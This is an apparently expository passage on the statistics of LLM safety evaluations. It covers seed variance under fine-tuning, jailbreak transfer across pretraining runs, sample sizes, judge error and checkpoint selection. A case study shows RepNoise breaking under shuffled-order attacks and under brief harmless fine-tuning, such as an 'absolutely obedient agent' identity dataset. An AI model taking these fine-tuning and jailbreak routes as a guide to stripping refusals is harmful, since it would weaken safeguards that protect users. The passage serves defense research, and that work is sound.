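Whether safety eroded depended heavily on the kind of fine-tuning data. Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca (programming instructions) raised harmful compliance in all 90 runs that used them. GSM8K's math problems and MedQA's medical exam questions mostly changed it by no more than a few points. The exception was the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo-2-13B, whose harmful compliance rose by 23 to 35 points after fine-tuning on GSM8K.

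The size of the rise could depend on the seed almost as much as on the data. These are some of the LoRA results, in percent of harmful prompts:

| Model and dataset | Before | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | 0.7 | 59.0 | 34.4 | 47.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, Alpaca | 3.1 | 24.7 | 26.4 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, Code-Alpaca | 1.4 | 13.2 | 35.8 | 10.1 |
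| Gemma-3-12B, Dolly | 7.3 | 14.6 | 9.7 | 18.1 |
| OLMo-2-13B, GSM8K | 1.0 | 25.0 | 24.3 | 35.8 |

Across the 40 combinations of model and dataset trained with LoRA, compliance differed between the three seeds by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. Training all the weights produced an even larger gap, with Llama's compliance after fine-tuning on Dolly at 53.5% for one seed and 84.4% for another. Disagreement over labels doesn't explain such gaps. A second judge from another model family scored the three Llama runs on Alpaca at 56.2%, 33.3% and 44.4%, close to the first judge's figures.

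Dividing the median range of 5 points by 1.69 gives a standard deviation of about 3, in line with the lower estimate from Fraser and colleagues. The method can be checked against the Llama runs on Alpaca, for which all three scores are available. Their range of 24.6 points gives an estimate of 14.5, while the direct calculation gives 12.3. The shortcut is good enough for judging whether a difference of 2 points could be chance, but the direct calculation is better when the individual scores are available.

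Individual cases can differ greatly from the median. The seeds differed by a median of 7 points on the three instruction datasets but only 1 point on GSM8K and MedQA, so a researcher who checked seeds only on math problems could wrongly conclude that they hardly matter. The gap exceeded 18 points in four of the 40 combinations, two of which involved Llama-3.1-8B with Alpaca or Dolly, popular choices for this kind of experiment. Gaps this large also make chance a more plausible explanation for the 22-point dip in the GuardSpace paper's undefended scores.

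The choice of seed can also change a yes-or-no conclusion. Cao and colleagues count refusal as weakened when compliance rises by at least 10 points. By that rule, fine-tuning on Dolly weakened Gemma's refusals with seed 2 but not with seeds 0 and 1. The classification differed between seeds in four of the 40 combinations.

Some of this variation may come from differences in the training examples rather than from the training process. Alpaca has about 52,000 examples and each run used 1,600, so the seed may also have determined which examples a model saw. Fraser and colleagues avoided this problem by training every model on their whole dataset.

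In four of the eight models, the three seeds rank in the same order after training on Alpaca as after training on Dolly, whereas chance would produce a match in one or two. This is weak evidence, and two of the other models show the reverse order. If the pattern is real, part of a seed's effect comes from something the two training runs share, such as the starting values of the LoRA matrices. Researchers could then cancel some of the noise between seeds by training the defended and undefended models with the same seeds and subtracting one model's score from the other's for each seed.

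Instruction data's effect on refusals recurs across seeds more reliably than *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, looked for emergent misalignment in 12 open models and found it consistently across seeds in only two. The comparison may not hold for models of sizes they did not test.

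### Models trained the same way can fail on different prompts

All these experiments started fine-tuning from a checkpoint that a company had already released. That checkpoint also depends on chance, because developers first pretrain a model on a huge amount of text and then post-train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and each stage has its own seeds.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, varied those earlier seeds. They pretrained three models on each of 25 data recipes (ways of selecting and filtering the pretraining text), then made two versions of each model by applying the same safety post-training with the examples in a different order. This produced 150 models with 1 billion parameters each. They did no further fine-tuning, so the study measures differences in refusal before any safety erosion.

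Each model gave 20 answers to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which wrap a harmful request in text meant to get past a model's refusals. The researchers calculated how often each prompt worked on each model and correlated these rates between pairs of models, correcting for the small number of answers per prompt. They also checked how often a prompt that worked at least nine times in ten on one model also worked that often on the other.

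| The two models share | Correlation between prompts' success rates | Reliable prompts that are also reliable on the other model |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run, with a different post-training seed | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| The same data recipe, with a different pretraining seed | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither the recipe nor the pretraining run | 0.779 | 58.7% |

Reordering the post-training examples barely changed which jailbreak prompts worked. A new pretraining run on the same data changed this considerably, almost as much as a run on different data. The most successful of 91 jailbreak templates was the same for both models in 67% of pairs that differed only in post-training seed, but in just 27% of pairs from different pretraining runs of the same recipe.

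Differences between data recipes accounted for 49% of the variance in average success rate, pretraining runs for 32% and post-training seeds for 19%, though these estimates are very uncertain (the interval for data recipes is 12% to 70%). A model's average typically differed from its recipe's average by 3.4 points. If the same shares apply to that figure, the order of the post-training examples alone contributes a standard deviation of roughly 2 points. These figures use the judge's scores, which are too high overall because the judge missed many refusals. It put average success at 52.8%, compared with 27.8% after the researchers corrected it using human labels.

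Recording a seed didn't make a pretraining run reproducible. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the models twice more with the same starting weights, seed and data order. After post-training, the average correlation between models from different runs among the three was 0.844. That is much closer to the 0.814 for different seeds of the same recipe than to the 0.985 for models that shared a pretraining run. Tiny rounding differences on GPUs can grow over a long run. They have less time to grow in a short LoRA run, so a recorded seed may be more useful there, but this experiment didn't test that.

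For defense research, the results mean that five fine-tuning seeds on Llama-3.1-8B still test only one pretraining run. This matters little to people who use that model, because they all download the same weights. It matters more when a paper attributes a difference between two models to their family or training data. When Chang and colleagues compared two recipes using one model from each, 23.4% of comparisons reversed the order given by all six models per recipe. Their models were small and shared one architecture, so the percentage may not hold for larger chat models, for which almost nobody can afford a second pretraining run.

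## What a few hundred harmful prompts can show

Even if researchers could repeat a training run exactly, the harm score would still depend on which harmful prompts they used to test the model. Most test sets contain a few hundred prompts, which is enough to show that a defense removes most of the harm fine-tuning causes, but often not enough to show that one good defense beats another.

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) lists the sizes of many common prompt sets, including JailbreakBench, XSTest, StrongREJECT and AdvBench. Fraser and colleagues report that SORRY-Bench has 440 prompts. HEx-PHI, which Qi, Zeng and colleagues used, has 330 prompts, and Nguyen and colleagues took 699 questions from BeaverTails-Evaluation. The last three columns of the table are calculated from the number of prompts alone.

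| Test set | Harmful prompts | 95% margin at a harm score of 10% | 95% margin at 50% | Upper limit after zero harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 100 | ±5.9 points | ±9.8 points | 3.6% |
| XSTest (unsafe prompts) | 200 | ±4.2 | ±6.9 | 1.8% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | ±3.3 | ±5.5 | 1.2% |
| HEx-PHI | 330 | ±3.2 | ±5.4 | 1.1% |
| SORRY-Bench | 440 | ±2.8 | ±4.7 | 0.8% |
| AdvBench | 520 | ±2.6 | ±4.3 | 0.7% |
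| BeaverTails-Evaluation | 699 | ±2.2 | ±3.7 | 0.5% |

Researchers often use only part of a prompt set. Beyer and colleagues found evaluations with as few as 40 or 50 prompts, and many researchers don't report how they chose the prompts.

### The error of a single rate

A judge labels each answer 1 for compliance or 0 for refusal. If a model complies with a share p of all such requests, a single label has a variance of p(1 − p). The harm score is the average of n labels, and averaging n independent labels divides the variance by n. The standard error, or the standard deviation of the score over repeated draws of n prompts, is therefore:

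standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a model that complies with 10% of requests, the standard error on 100 prompts is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100), or 3 percentage points. About 95% of scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, which gives the margin of 5.9 points in the table. Halving the margin takes four times as many prompts.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the standard error beside every score, and treats a test's questions as a random sample from a much larger set. But people write harmful prompts, or have a model write them, and keep the ones they like, so the prompts aren't a random sample. The standard error therefore estimates how much the score would vary with new prompts made in the same way, and we can infer little from it about other kinds of request. Sampling error is unlikely to explain, for example, why replay's gain on Llama was so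 much larger on HarmBench than on AdvBench.

The formula breaks down when a model gives no harmful answers at all. The estimated rate is then 0 and so is the standard error, as if 100 prompts had proved the model perfectly safe. To get an exact interval, one can look for the true rate at which 100 prompts would produce no harmful answers only 2.5% of the time:

(1 − p)^100 = 0.025, so p = 1 − 0.025^(1/100) = 3.6%

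A model with a perfect score on JailbreakBench could therefore still comply with one harmful request in 28. (The 2.5% belongs to a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% on each side.)

Researchers disagree about how often this problem matters. Miller relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages of many independent values roughly follow a bell curve. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, accepts this approximation for tests with more than about 100 questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) dispute this in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. In their simulated tests with known true rates, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time at 100 questions. Bootstrapping, which recalculates the score on random resamples of the data, also performed poorly. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, either of which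 takes a line or two of code.

The shortfall of 2.5 percentage points understates the problem for good defenses, because their simulation drew true rates evenly from 0% to 100%, while good defenses produce rates near 0%. If a defended model truly complies with 1% of requests, there is a 37% chance (0.99^100) that 100 prompts draw no harmful answer. When that happens, the bell-curve interval shrinks to a single point and misses the true rate. The choice of method hardly matters in the middle of the range. For 75 harmful answers to 150 prompts, the exact interval that Beyer and colleagues give runs from 41.7% to 58.3%, and the bell curve gives 42.0% to 58.0%. So Bowyer and colleagues are right about well-defended models, but Miller's simpler formula is good enough for most undefended ones.

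### Telling two models apart

If the two models in a comparison (the "arms" of the experiment) answer separate sets of prompts, the sampling variances of their scores add. Miller gives a general formula for planning such a comparison. With one answer per prompt, the number of prompts needed in each arm is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). Distinguishing a harm score of 10% from one of 5% takes 432 prompts per arm by this formula, or about 435 by a common variant that pools the two rates. With 100 prompts per arm, researchers would detect the difference only about one time in four. Distinguishing 10% from 7% takes about 1,350 prompts per arm, nearly twice as many as the largest set in the table.

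Large effects can be detected with far fewer prompts. About a dozen per arm can roughly distinguish a 60% rate from a 10% rate, and Beyer and colleagues accept that small sets can be enough for effects this large. The size of the test set matters most when researchers rank defenses that all work fairly well.

Researchers usually put the same prompts to both models, and this allows a more sensitive test. Nearly every model refuses some requests, and many models answer others. Comparing the two models prompt by prompt removes this shared difficulty. McNemar's test ignores prompts on which both models comply or both refuse, and uses only two counts:

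- b is the number of prompts on which only the undefended model complies.
- c is the number on which only the defended model complies.

The gain is (b − c)/n. If the defense had no effect, each of the b + c disagreements would be equally likely to go either way. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

How many prompts pairing saves depends on how far the two models' failures overlap. Each row below compares a harm score of 10% with one of 5%, at 80% power:

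| Both comply | Only the undefended model complies | Only the defended model complies | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (no more overlap than chance) | 9.5% | 4.5% | 432 |
| 3% | 7% | 2% | 275 |
| 5% (complete overlap) | 5% | 0% | 150 |

The coin-toss calculation also gives a quick check on published results. If there are five disagreements and all favor the defense, the p-value is 2 × (1/2)^5, or 0.063. With six, it is 0.031, so a difference of fewer than six answers cannot be significant at the usual 5% level. Six answers are 6 percentage points on a test with 100 prompts and 2.4 points on one with 250.

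Yang and colleagues appear, from their scores, to have used 250 prompts. If so, AsFT beat SafeInstr by five answers on Qwen-2 and four on Gemma-2, margins too small for any paired test to confirm. Its lead of 32 answers on Llama-2 would pass such a test regardless of how the two methods' failures overlapped.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) gives an example of what pairing adds, though it covers safeguards placed around a model, not fine-tuning defenses. One safeguard lowered attack success from 74% to 65%. When the attempts were paired, 43 succeeded only without the safeguard and 15 only with it, for a p-value of 0.0003. This p-value is probably too small, because the 300 attempts were three rounds on the same 100 requests and so weren't fully independent. A reader who saw only the 95% intervals for the two rates, 69% to 79% and 59% to 70%, could easily put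 the difference down to chance, because the intervals overlap slightly.

Wang estimated how much pairing and averaging help on a coding test with 164 problems. Two typical models had to differ by 11 points to be distinguishable without pairing and by 8 points with it. Averaging repeated answers as well reduced this to between 2 and 4 points. All of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, so the reductions may be different for refusals. Readers can run a paired test only if the researchers publish a label for every prompt, since the two overall percentages don't show how often the models had the same result on the same prompt.

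### Near-duplicate prompts

The formulas above assume that each prompt provides new information. Beyer and colleagues criticize AdvBench and XSTest for repetitive prompts, and note that another set, HarmfulQA, has 20 prompts asking how to use cultural studies for one harmful end or another. A model that refuses one of these will probably refuse most of the others. Survey statisticians measure the resulting loss of information with the design effect:

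design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of prompts in each group of related prompts, and ρ is the correlation between labels within a group. Dividing the total number of prompts by the design effect gives the number of independent prompts that would be equally informative.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested this formula on math problems made from templates. When 100 problems came from 100 templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points over repeated draws. When they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each, the standard deviation rose to 9.2 points. The correlation between variants of the same template was about 0.74, which gives a design effect of 7.7, so the 100 problems were worth about 13 independent ones. The formula still underestimated the increase in spread because it doesn't account for the limited number of templates. An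 ordinary 95% interval contained the true score only 51% of the time.

Harmful prompts may be much less alike than variants of one math problem. Qiu found a correlation of only about 0.04 between coding tasks from the same software project. If the ten prompts SORRY-Bench has for each kind of harm correlated at 0.2, its 440 prompts would provide as much information as about 157 independent prompts. This applies only if a researcher treats the 44 kinds of harm as a sample of a longer list. If the researcher is interested in only those 44, covering each one equally makes the score more precise.

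Miller's solution is a clustered standard error, which accounts for how labels vary together within each group. On one reading test, it was three times the ordinary standard error. Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that the clustered version is still too small when data are scarce, and they recommend a Bayesian model of the groups instead. Qiu found a similar problem when resampling whole templates. With ten templates, the 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time. Qiu instead takes the correlation from earlier results on other problems, which works better but requires such results. Removing near-duplicates before the test is simpler when possible.

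### Adding the variation between training runs

A paired test with one training run per method can show that two checkpoints differ, but not that the methods do. For example, Cao and colleagues used the same recipe, with no defense, to train Llama-3.1-8B models on Alpaca with different seeds. Two of these models still differed by 71 harmful answers on 288 prompts, and McNemar's test gives a p-value below 0.0001 however much their harmful answers overlap.

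In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) draw the same distinction between a trained model and the procedure that produced it. They trained BERT, an early Google language model, 25 times with different seeds. They also proposed an error estimate that resamples seeds and test examples together, so that it covers random variation from both.

A formula can combine the errors in a similar way. Suppose that each result is the sum of an overall average, a shift due to the seed, a shift due to the prompt, and a residual specific to that seed and prompt (which includes chance in sampling the answer). For S seeds tested on the same n prompts, the variance of the mean score is:

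variance = σ²seed/S + σ²prompt/n + σ²residual/(S × n)

Adding prompts reduces the second and third terms but not the first, because a seed that weakens refusal tends to do so on many prompts. Adding seeds reduces the first and third terms and leaves the second, which is the error from the choice of prompts. The spread between seeds on a fixed set of prompts therefore doesn't measure that error, and Wang criticizes researchers who use that spread as their only measure of noise.

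Assume a seed deviation of 4 points, which is close to the estimate from the most extreme case of Fraser and colleagues. Even with unlimited prompts, the difference between two arms then has these 95% margins:

one run per arm: 1.96 × √(2 × 4²) = 11.1 points

five runs per arm: 1.96 × √(2 × 4² / 5) = 5.0 points

With a more typical deviation of 2.5 points, the margins are 6.9 and 3.1.

Using a limited number of prompts adds to this uncertainty. When both arms answer the same prompts, the shared difficulty cancels out, but the defense may still help more on some prompts than on others. The table uses illustrative standard deviations of 30 points for the variation in the defense's effect between prompts and 30 points for the residual in each arm. The seed standard deviation is again 4 points.

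| Shared prompts | 1 run per arm | 3 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±15.1 points | ±9.9 | ±8.5 | ±7.3 |
| 440 | ±12.1 | ±7.4 | ±6.0 | ±4.7 |
| Unlimited | ±11.1 | ±6.4 | ±5.0 | ±3.5 |

Under these assumptions, three runs per arm on 100 prompts give a more precise estimate of the gain than one run per arm on any number of prompts. A researcher with one run per arm on JailbreakBench who can add either more prompts or two more runs per arm would do better to add the runs.

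All these margins rely on the normal approximation, which is weak with only a few seeds. The multiplier of 1.96 is for a known seed deviation, but researchers usually have to estimate it from the same few runs. Student's t-distribution accounts for this with a larger multiplier: 2.31 for five runs per arm, 2.78 for three and 4.30 for two. With unlimited prompts, the margin rises from 5.0 to 5.8 points for five runs and from 7.8 to 17.2 for two. Researchers cannot estimate the seed deviation from one run per arm.

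The t-distribution still assumes that scores from different seeds follow a bell curve, which is doubtful for a defense that holds in most runs and collapses in a few. If each run has a 10% chance of collapse, there is a 59% chance that a test with five runs will include no collapses.

Pairing can reduce seed error as well as prompt error. Sellam and colleagues recommend it when researchers can apply a change to the same trained checkpoint they use as the baseline. Post-tuning defenses suit this design because researchers can compare a fine-tuned model with its repaired version. If the seed effects in the two arms correlate at 0.75, the single-run margin falls by half, from 11.1 to 5.5 points.

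Many researchers also set the temperature to 0 to reduce noise in the answers. Miller advises against this, because it changes the model's behavior and can turn small differences between prompts into large ones. Wang's measurements on a code-reasoning test support the warning. Lowering the temperature from 0.8 to 0.2 reduced the noise from sampling answers but increased the noise from the choice of questions, and the total stayed about the same.

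Beyer and colleagues also prefer sampling, because chat services normally sample their answers. Averaging several sampled answers to each prompt reduces the residual without changing the model's behavior. In one of Miller's examples, questions range evenly from very easy to very hard. Two answers per question cut the combined variance from prompts and answers by a third, and four cut it by half. More answers can't cut it by more than two thirds, because the questions still differ in difficulty.

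### Judge error

So far the calculations have treated the judge's labels as correct. To check one judge's consistency, Alotaibi and Ahmed had it grade identical responses twice. Between 1% and 8% of the labels flipped, depending on the safeguard, even though each label was the majority of repeated judgments. When they compared single calls at temperature 0, the label changed in 4.7% of pairs.

With 440 prompts and a flip rate of 4.7%, about 21 answers would get different labels when two identical sets are judged. These disagreements wouldn't favor either model on average, but they would add noise with a standard deviation of about 1 point to the gain. This is small compared with the variation between seeds, but it matters when two defenses differ by only 1 or 2 points. Alotaibi and Ahmed reduced the problem by taking a majority of five judgments and giving identical texts the same label.

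Their judge, a safety-trained language model, also declined to grade 240 of 8,003 responses. A second judge rated 167 of these harmful. Counting every missing grade as a safe answer would have lowered measured attack success under the main attack by 7 to 9 points for most of the safeguards.

More prompts reduce random flips but not systematic errors. Suppose a judge misses a share m of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of safe ones. It will then report:

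reported harm score = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

If m = 15% and f = 3%, an undefended model with a true harm score of 40% gets a reported score of 35.8%, and a defended model with a true score of 5% gets 7.1%. The reported gain is 28.7 points, but the true gain is 35.

Judge errors that differ between the two models can distort the comparison more. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that small changes, such as a different writing style, could raise a judge's rate of missed harmful answers by up to 24 percentage points. That is enough to make a model with a true harm score of 40% appear 9.6 points safer (40% of 24). Testing the model on ten times as many prompts would only make the false result look more certain.

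A published comparison of two commercial models shows how much the result can depend on the labels. Beyer and colleagues re-examined StrongREJECT results for OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reading the counts off a chart. With the automated judge's labels, o1 gave safe answers to 274 of 313 prompts and Claude to 247, and the p-value was about 0.004. With human labels, the scores were 92% and 90%, and the p-value was about 0.38. Beyer and colleagues had only the totals, so they had to use an unpaired test, and a paired test might have found a difference even with the human labels. But the choice of test doesn't affect the gap itself, which shrank from about 9 points to 2.

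Researchers could correct the scores for the judge's errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplies attack success by the judge's precision, the share of its harmful labels that people confirm. This removes false alarms but doesn't add back the harmful answers the judge missed. Precision also depends on how safe the model is. For the judge with m = 15% and f = 3%, precision is 95% on the undefended model and only 60% on the defended one, so researchers need to measure it separately for each.

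Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 answers by hand for each new attack or defense. That is practical and would catch a serious problem with the judge, but it can't settle small differences. If people disagree with the judge on 10 of 100 answers, the margin of error on that 10% rate is about 6 points, the same as for a 10% harm score on 100 prompts.

### Reporting the best of many checkpoints

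Researchers often train several versions of a defense, or save several checkpoints, and report the one with the lowest harm score. The more they try, the more this inflates the result. If k checkpoints are equally good on average and their scores vary with a standard deviation of σ, the best one will look better than the average by about this much:

| Checkpoints tried | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
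| Expected advantage of the best | 0.56σ | 1.16σ | 1.54σ | 1.87σ | 2.16σ |

Part of this advantage may be real for the chosen checkpoint. Suppose true differences between seeds have a standard deviation of 4 points, and measurement adds independent error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The combined standard deviation is √(4² + 3²), or 5 points, so the best of ten checkpoints will look about 7.7 points safer than the average. On new prompts, it will keep about 16/25 of that advantage, or 4.9 points. Someone who downloads this checkpoint gets that remaining advantage, but retraining the defense with a new seed gives no expected advantage over the average.

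Checkpoints from one training run usually resemble each other, so choosing the best of ten checkpoints inflates the result less than choosing the best of ten separate runs. A comparison with an undefended baseline is also unfair if researchers choose the best of ten defended models but train the baseline only once.

Searching for the strongest attack makes a defense look worse. TamperBench, for example, selects the strongest from 40 trials. This suits a worst-case test, but the selected score still partly reflects measurement luck.

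A judge's false positives add up when an attacker samples many answers to each prompt and needs only one success. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers as harmful, and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 safe answers. Beyer and colleagues recommend accounting for the judge's false positive rate and checking apparent successes by hand.

Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing a checkpoint on one set of prompts and reporting its score on another. Beyer and colleagues propose that new benchmarks include a small development set for such exploratory work. Using separate prompts removes the luck in measurement, but the checkpoint may still come from a lucky seed. A claim about the method therefore also needs new training runs, with the settings fixed before anyone sees their scores.

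## RepNoise re-run with shuffled training data

RepNoise is one of the few defenses that researchers have tested again with new seeds. In the original experiments, it kept a Llama-2 chat model almost as safe after harmful fine-tuning as before. It did much worse with some seeds in later reports by its inventors, by Qi and colleagues, and by the inventors of the rival method BECON. The three groups varied different parts of the experiment, and their results support different conclusions.

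### How RepNoise works

A chat model that refuses harmful requests usually still contains the information needed to answer them, so a short fine-tuning run can make it answer. *Representation Noising* proposes damaging that information before release by pushing the model's representations of harmful text (the activations each layer computes from it) towards random noise.

The inventors trained on 10,000 harmful questions from BeaverTails, each paired with a harmful answer and a safe one, usually a refusal. Each training step has five parts:

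1. Compute the ordinary training loss on the safe answers. Lowering this loss preserves the model's refusals and general ability.
2. Run the harmful answers through the model and collect the activations at every layer. A mask leaves out the words that the safe and harmful texts share, mainly the question, because the model must still understand a harmful question in order to refuse it.
3. At each layer, try to predict the harmful answer from that layer's activations alone, and compute the loss. Training pushes this loss up, which makes the harmful answer harder to predict.
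4. Draw random numbers from a bell curve and measure how far the harmful activations are from them. Training pushes this distance down.
5. Update the weights using all three quantities together:

loss = L_safe + β × L_noise − α × log(L_harmful)

L_noise and L_harmful are averages over the layers. The logarithm keeps the last term from overwhelming the others. For the main results, the inventors set α to 1 and β to 0.001. (These symbols follow the paper's algorithm; its main text swaps them.)

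Adding noise alone isn't enough. Without the term that raises the harmful loss, the attacked model scored at least as high for harm as an undefended one. The defense also gave no protection when RepNoise's developers froze roughly the first ten of the model's 32 layers while training it.

### The original result and its limits

The RepNoise paper tested the defense by training the model for one epoch on harmful BeaverTails examples. The model then answered 300 harmful questions, and its harm score was the average probability of harm, from 0 to 1, that a classifier assigned to the answers. Before this training, the defended and undefended models both scored 0.05.

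| Learning rate | Harmful examples | Undefended | RepNoise | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00003 | 1,000 | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| 0.00003 | 10,000 | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| 0.00006 | 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| 0.00006 | 10,000 | 0.72 | 0.13 | 0.59 |
| 0.00008 | 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.63 |
| 0.00008 | 10,000 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.61 |

The gains are much too large to be explained by the choice of 300 questions. The RepNoise paper also reports a p-value below 0.001 for the method's resistance, but each attack was run only once, so no test on these scores can show how much another run would differ.

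The RepNoise paper reports the method's limits, though many of the details are in appendices. Fine-tuning on 10,000 examples at a learning rate of 0.0003 raised the defended model's score to 0.74. A second epoch also broke the defense at learning rates of 0.00008 and above. The protection also depended on the attacker's data. An attack with 100 examples based on HEx-PHI questions produced a score of 0.74, while the same attack with 100 BeaverTails examples produced 0.06.

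RepNoise's settings needed careful tuning. Doubling the defense's learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00004 let the strongest attack in the table raise harm to 0.74 instead of 0.12. Training the defense for two epochs raised harm to 0.78. Harm reached 0.38 with β ten times higher and 0.75 with β ten times lower. The chosen settings came from a grid search whose listed values allow 630 combinations.

With settings searched separately for each new model, Llama-2-13B and four Qwen models had harm scores of at most 0.12 after the attacks, compared with 0.50 to 0.79 without the defense. This is some evidence that the defense transfers to other models, but RepNoise's inventors warn that very low scores often mean the attack destroyed the model's ability to write sensibly. That also happened to Llama-2-7B at learning rates of 0.00004 and 0.00007, both within the table's range. A broken model is of little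 use to an attacker, but its low harm score doesn't show that it still refuses harmful requests.

### Shuffling the attacker's data

Qi and colleagues attacked the RepNoise checkpoint that its developers had released. They used the developers' code, hyperparameters, data and classifier, and changed only the order of the training examples. The original code kept the examples in a fixed order and used greedy decoding (temperature 0), so it had no randomness. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran every attack with five seeds, on both the defended model and ordinary Llama-2-7B-Chat.

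The re-run reproduced the published harmfulness scores with shuffling off. The published scores also fell within the range of the five runs with shuffling on, so RepNoise's developers had reported their own run accurately. But at learning rates of 0.00006 and 0.00008, the worst of the five shuffled runs made the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one. The published scores at those rates are 0.10 to 0.13 with RepNoise and 0.72 to 0.74 without it. Changing only the order of the training examples could therefore raise the score by about 0.6, which would cancel nearly all of RepNoise's benefit.

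This is about twice the largest gap that Cao and colleagues found between seeds when they fine-tuned undefended models on harmless data. The two studies measured harm differently, so the comparison is rough. Still, the undefended score was between 0.72 and 0.74 in five of the six original attacks, which suggests the baseline is fairly steady once the attack is strong enough. If so, most of the uncertainty in RepNoise's gain comes from the defended model.

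Repeating the attack costs very little. RepNoise's inventors estimated that an attack with 10,000 examples takes 26 minutes on four rented GPUs and costs at most 1.40 Canadian dollars, the price of a full hour. At each setting where the defense broke, at least one attack in five succeeded. If the true rate is one in five, an attacker would need five attempts on average, costing about 7 Canadian dollars in total.

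Qi and colleagues recommend attacking a defense with several seeds and reporting the worst result, because the defender can't control which seed an attacker uses. Researchers who follow this advice also need to report the number of seeds, since the worst of 50 runs will usually be worse than the worst of five. Qi and colleagues plot the average and range for each attack but don't list the five scores, so readers can't count how many of the runs broke the defense. (They found the same weakness in TAR, another alignment-stage defense.)

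### A second training program

Qi and colleagues also rebuilt the attack with Hugging Face's SFT Trainer, a widely used training program, and checked with RepNoise's developers that their re-implementation was correct. The new attack broke the defense more consistently and left the defended model as vulnerable as ordinary Llama-2.

An error in the original program may explain part of the difference. Training programs add padding to short examples so that every example in a batch has the same length, and the loss should ignore this padding. The original program computed the loss on the padding and the question as well as the answer, so part of each update trained the model to predict padding. The new program computed the loss only on the answer.

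Qi and colleagues also switched from greedy decoding to sampling at a temperature of 0.9. This probably made little difference, because the RepNoise paper compared greedy decoding with a form of sampling after three of its attacks, and the scores differed by at most 0.02.

An independently written attack revealed the padding error. More seeds would not have, because every run of the original program contained it. A defense needs to pass tests with multiple seeds and with an independently written attack, since the two find different problems.

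Neither check could fix the overlap between the BeaverTails training and test data, because Qi and colleagues kept the same data to stay close to the original setup. The training data for both the defense and the attack contained 75.3% of the test items, although the RepNoise paper describes the test samples as unseen. The overlap could bias the gain in either direction, since both the defense and the attack trained on test questions.

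### Harmless fine-tuning

Most people who fine-tune a model aren't trying to make it harmful, and RepNoise may not help them. Its inventors fine-tuned both models on Alpaca and had GPT-4 rate the answers to harmful prompts from 1 to 5. The undefended model's average rose from 1.02 to 1.68, and the defended model's rose from 1.16 to 2.13. The gain is therefore negative:

1.68 − 2.13 = −0.45

*Representation Noising* nevertheless calls this a successful defense, on the grounds that 2.13 is far from a large increase in harm. The defended model in this test had a β of 4 instead of 0.001, so the result may not apply to the released checkpoint.

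Qi and colleagues tested the released checkpoint by training it for 25 epochs on only 100 harmless examples, with five runs for each of two datasets. One dataset gave the model a new identity as an "absolutely obedient agent", and the other contained Alpaca examples that earlier researchers had selected as likely to weaken safety. In both cases, the model largely recovered its ability to answer harmful questions.

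The model can't have learned the harmful answers from these examples, so it must still have held much of the information that RepNoise was supposed to remove. If RepNoise hides this information rather than erasing it, an attack's success may depend on whether the updates happen to uncover it. That would help explain why changing the order of the data can matter so much, although nobody has tested this directly.

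### Seeds in the defense's own training

RepNoise's inventors had found a similar problem before Qi and colleagues did. An appendix to the RepNoise paper lists the scores for three seeds, including seed 42, which they used for the main results. The last three columns of the table below add the undefended scores from the main results and the resulting averages.

| Attack | Seed 42 | Seed 7 | Seed 17 | Average of the three | Undefended | Average gain |
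|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 examples, learning rate 0.00006 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 1,000 examples, learning rate 0.00008 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| 10,000 examples, learning rate 0.00008 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.19 |

Against the strongest of these attacks, the average gain is less than a third of the gain with seed 42. The average describes no single run well, because the defense either held or failed completely, with every score below 0.14 or above 0.74.

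The appendix contradicts itself about seed 17. In the text, the defense with that seed survived three epochs at a learning rate of 0.00008, which would make it the strongest of the three seeds, but in the table it failed after one epoch at the same rate. Seed 7 failed at that rate in both, so at least one of the three seeds failed even if the text is correct.

RepNoise's developers explain that they left averages over seeds out of the main paper because the method was so sensitive. They also write that "the random seeds were cherry-picked", but the word "not" is almost certainly missing, because elsewhere they say they chose seed 42 at random and did not optimize it. Seed 42 may still have had an advantage, because they used it for all experiments unless noted otherwise, presumably including the search for the best settings. Such a search favors settings that happen to work well with that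 seed.

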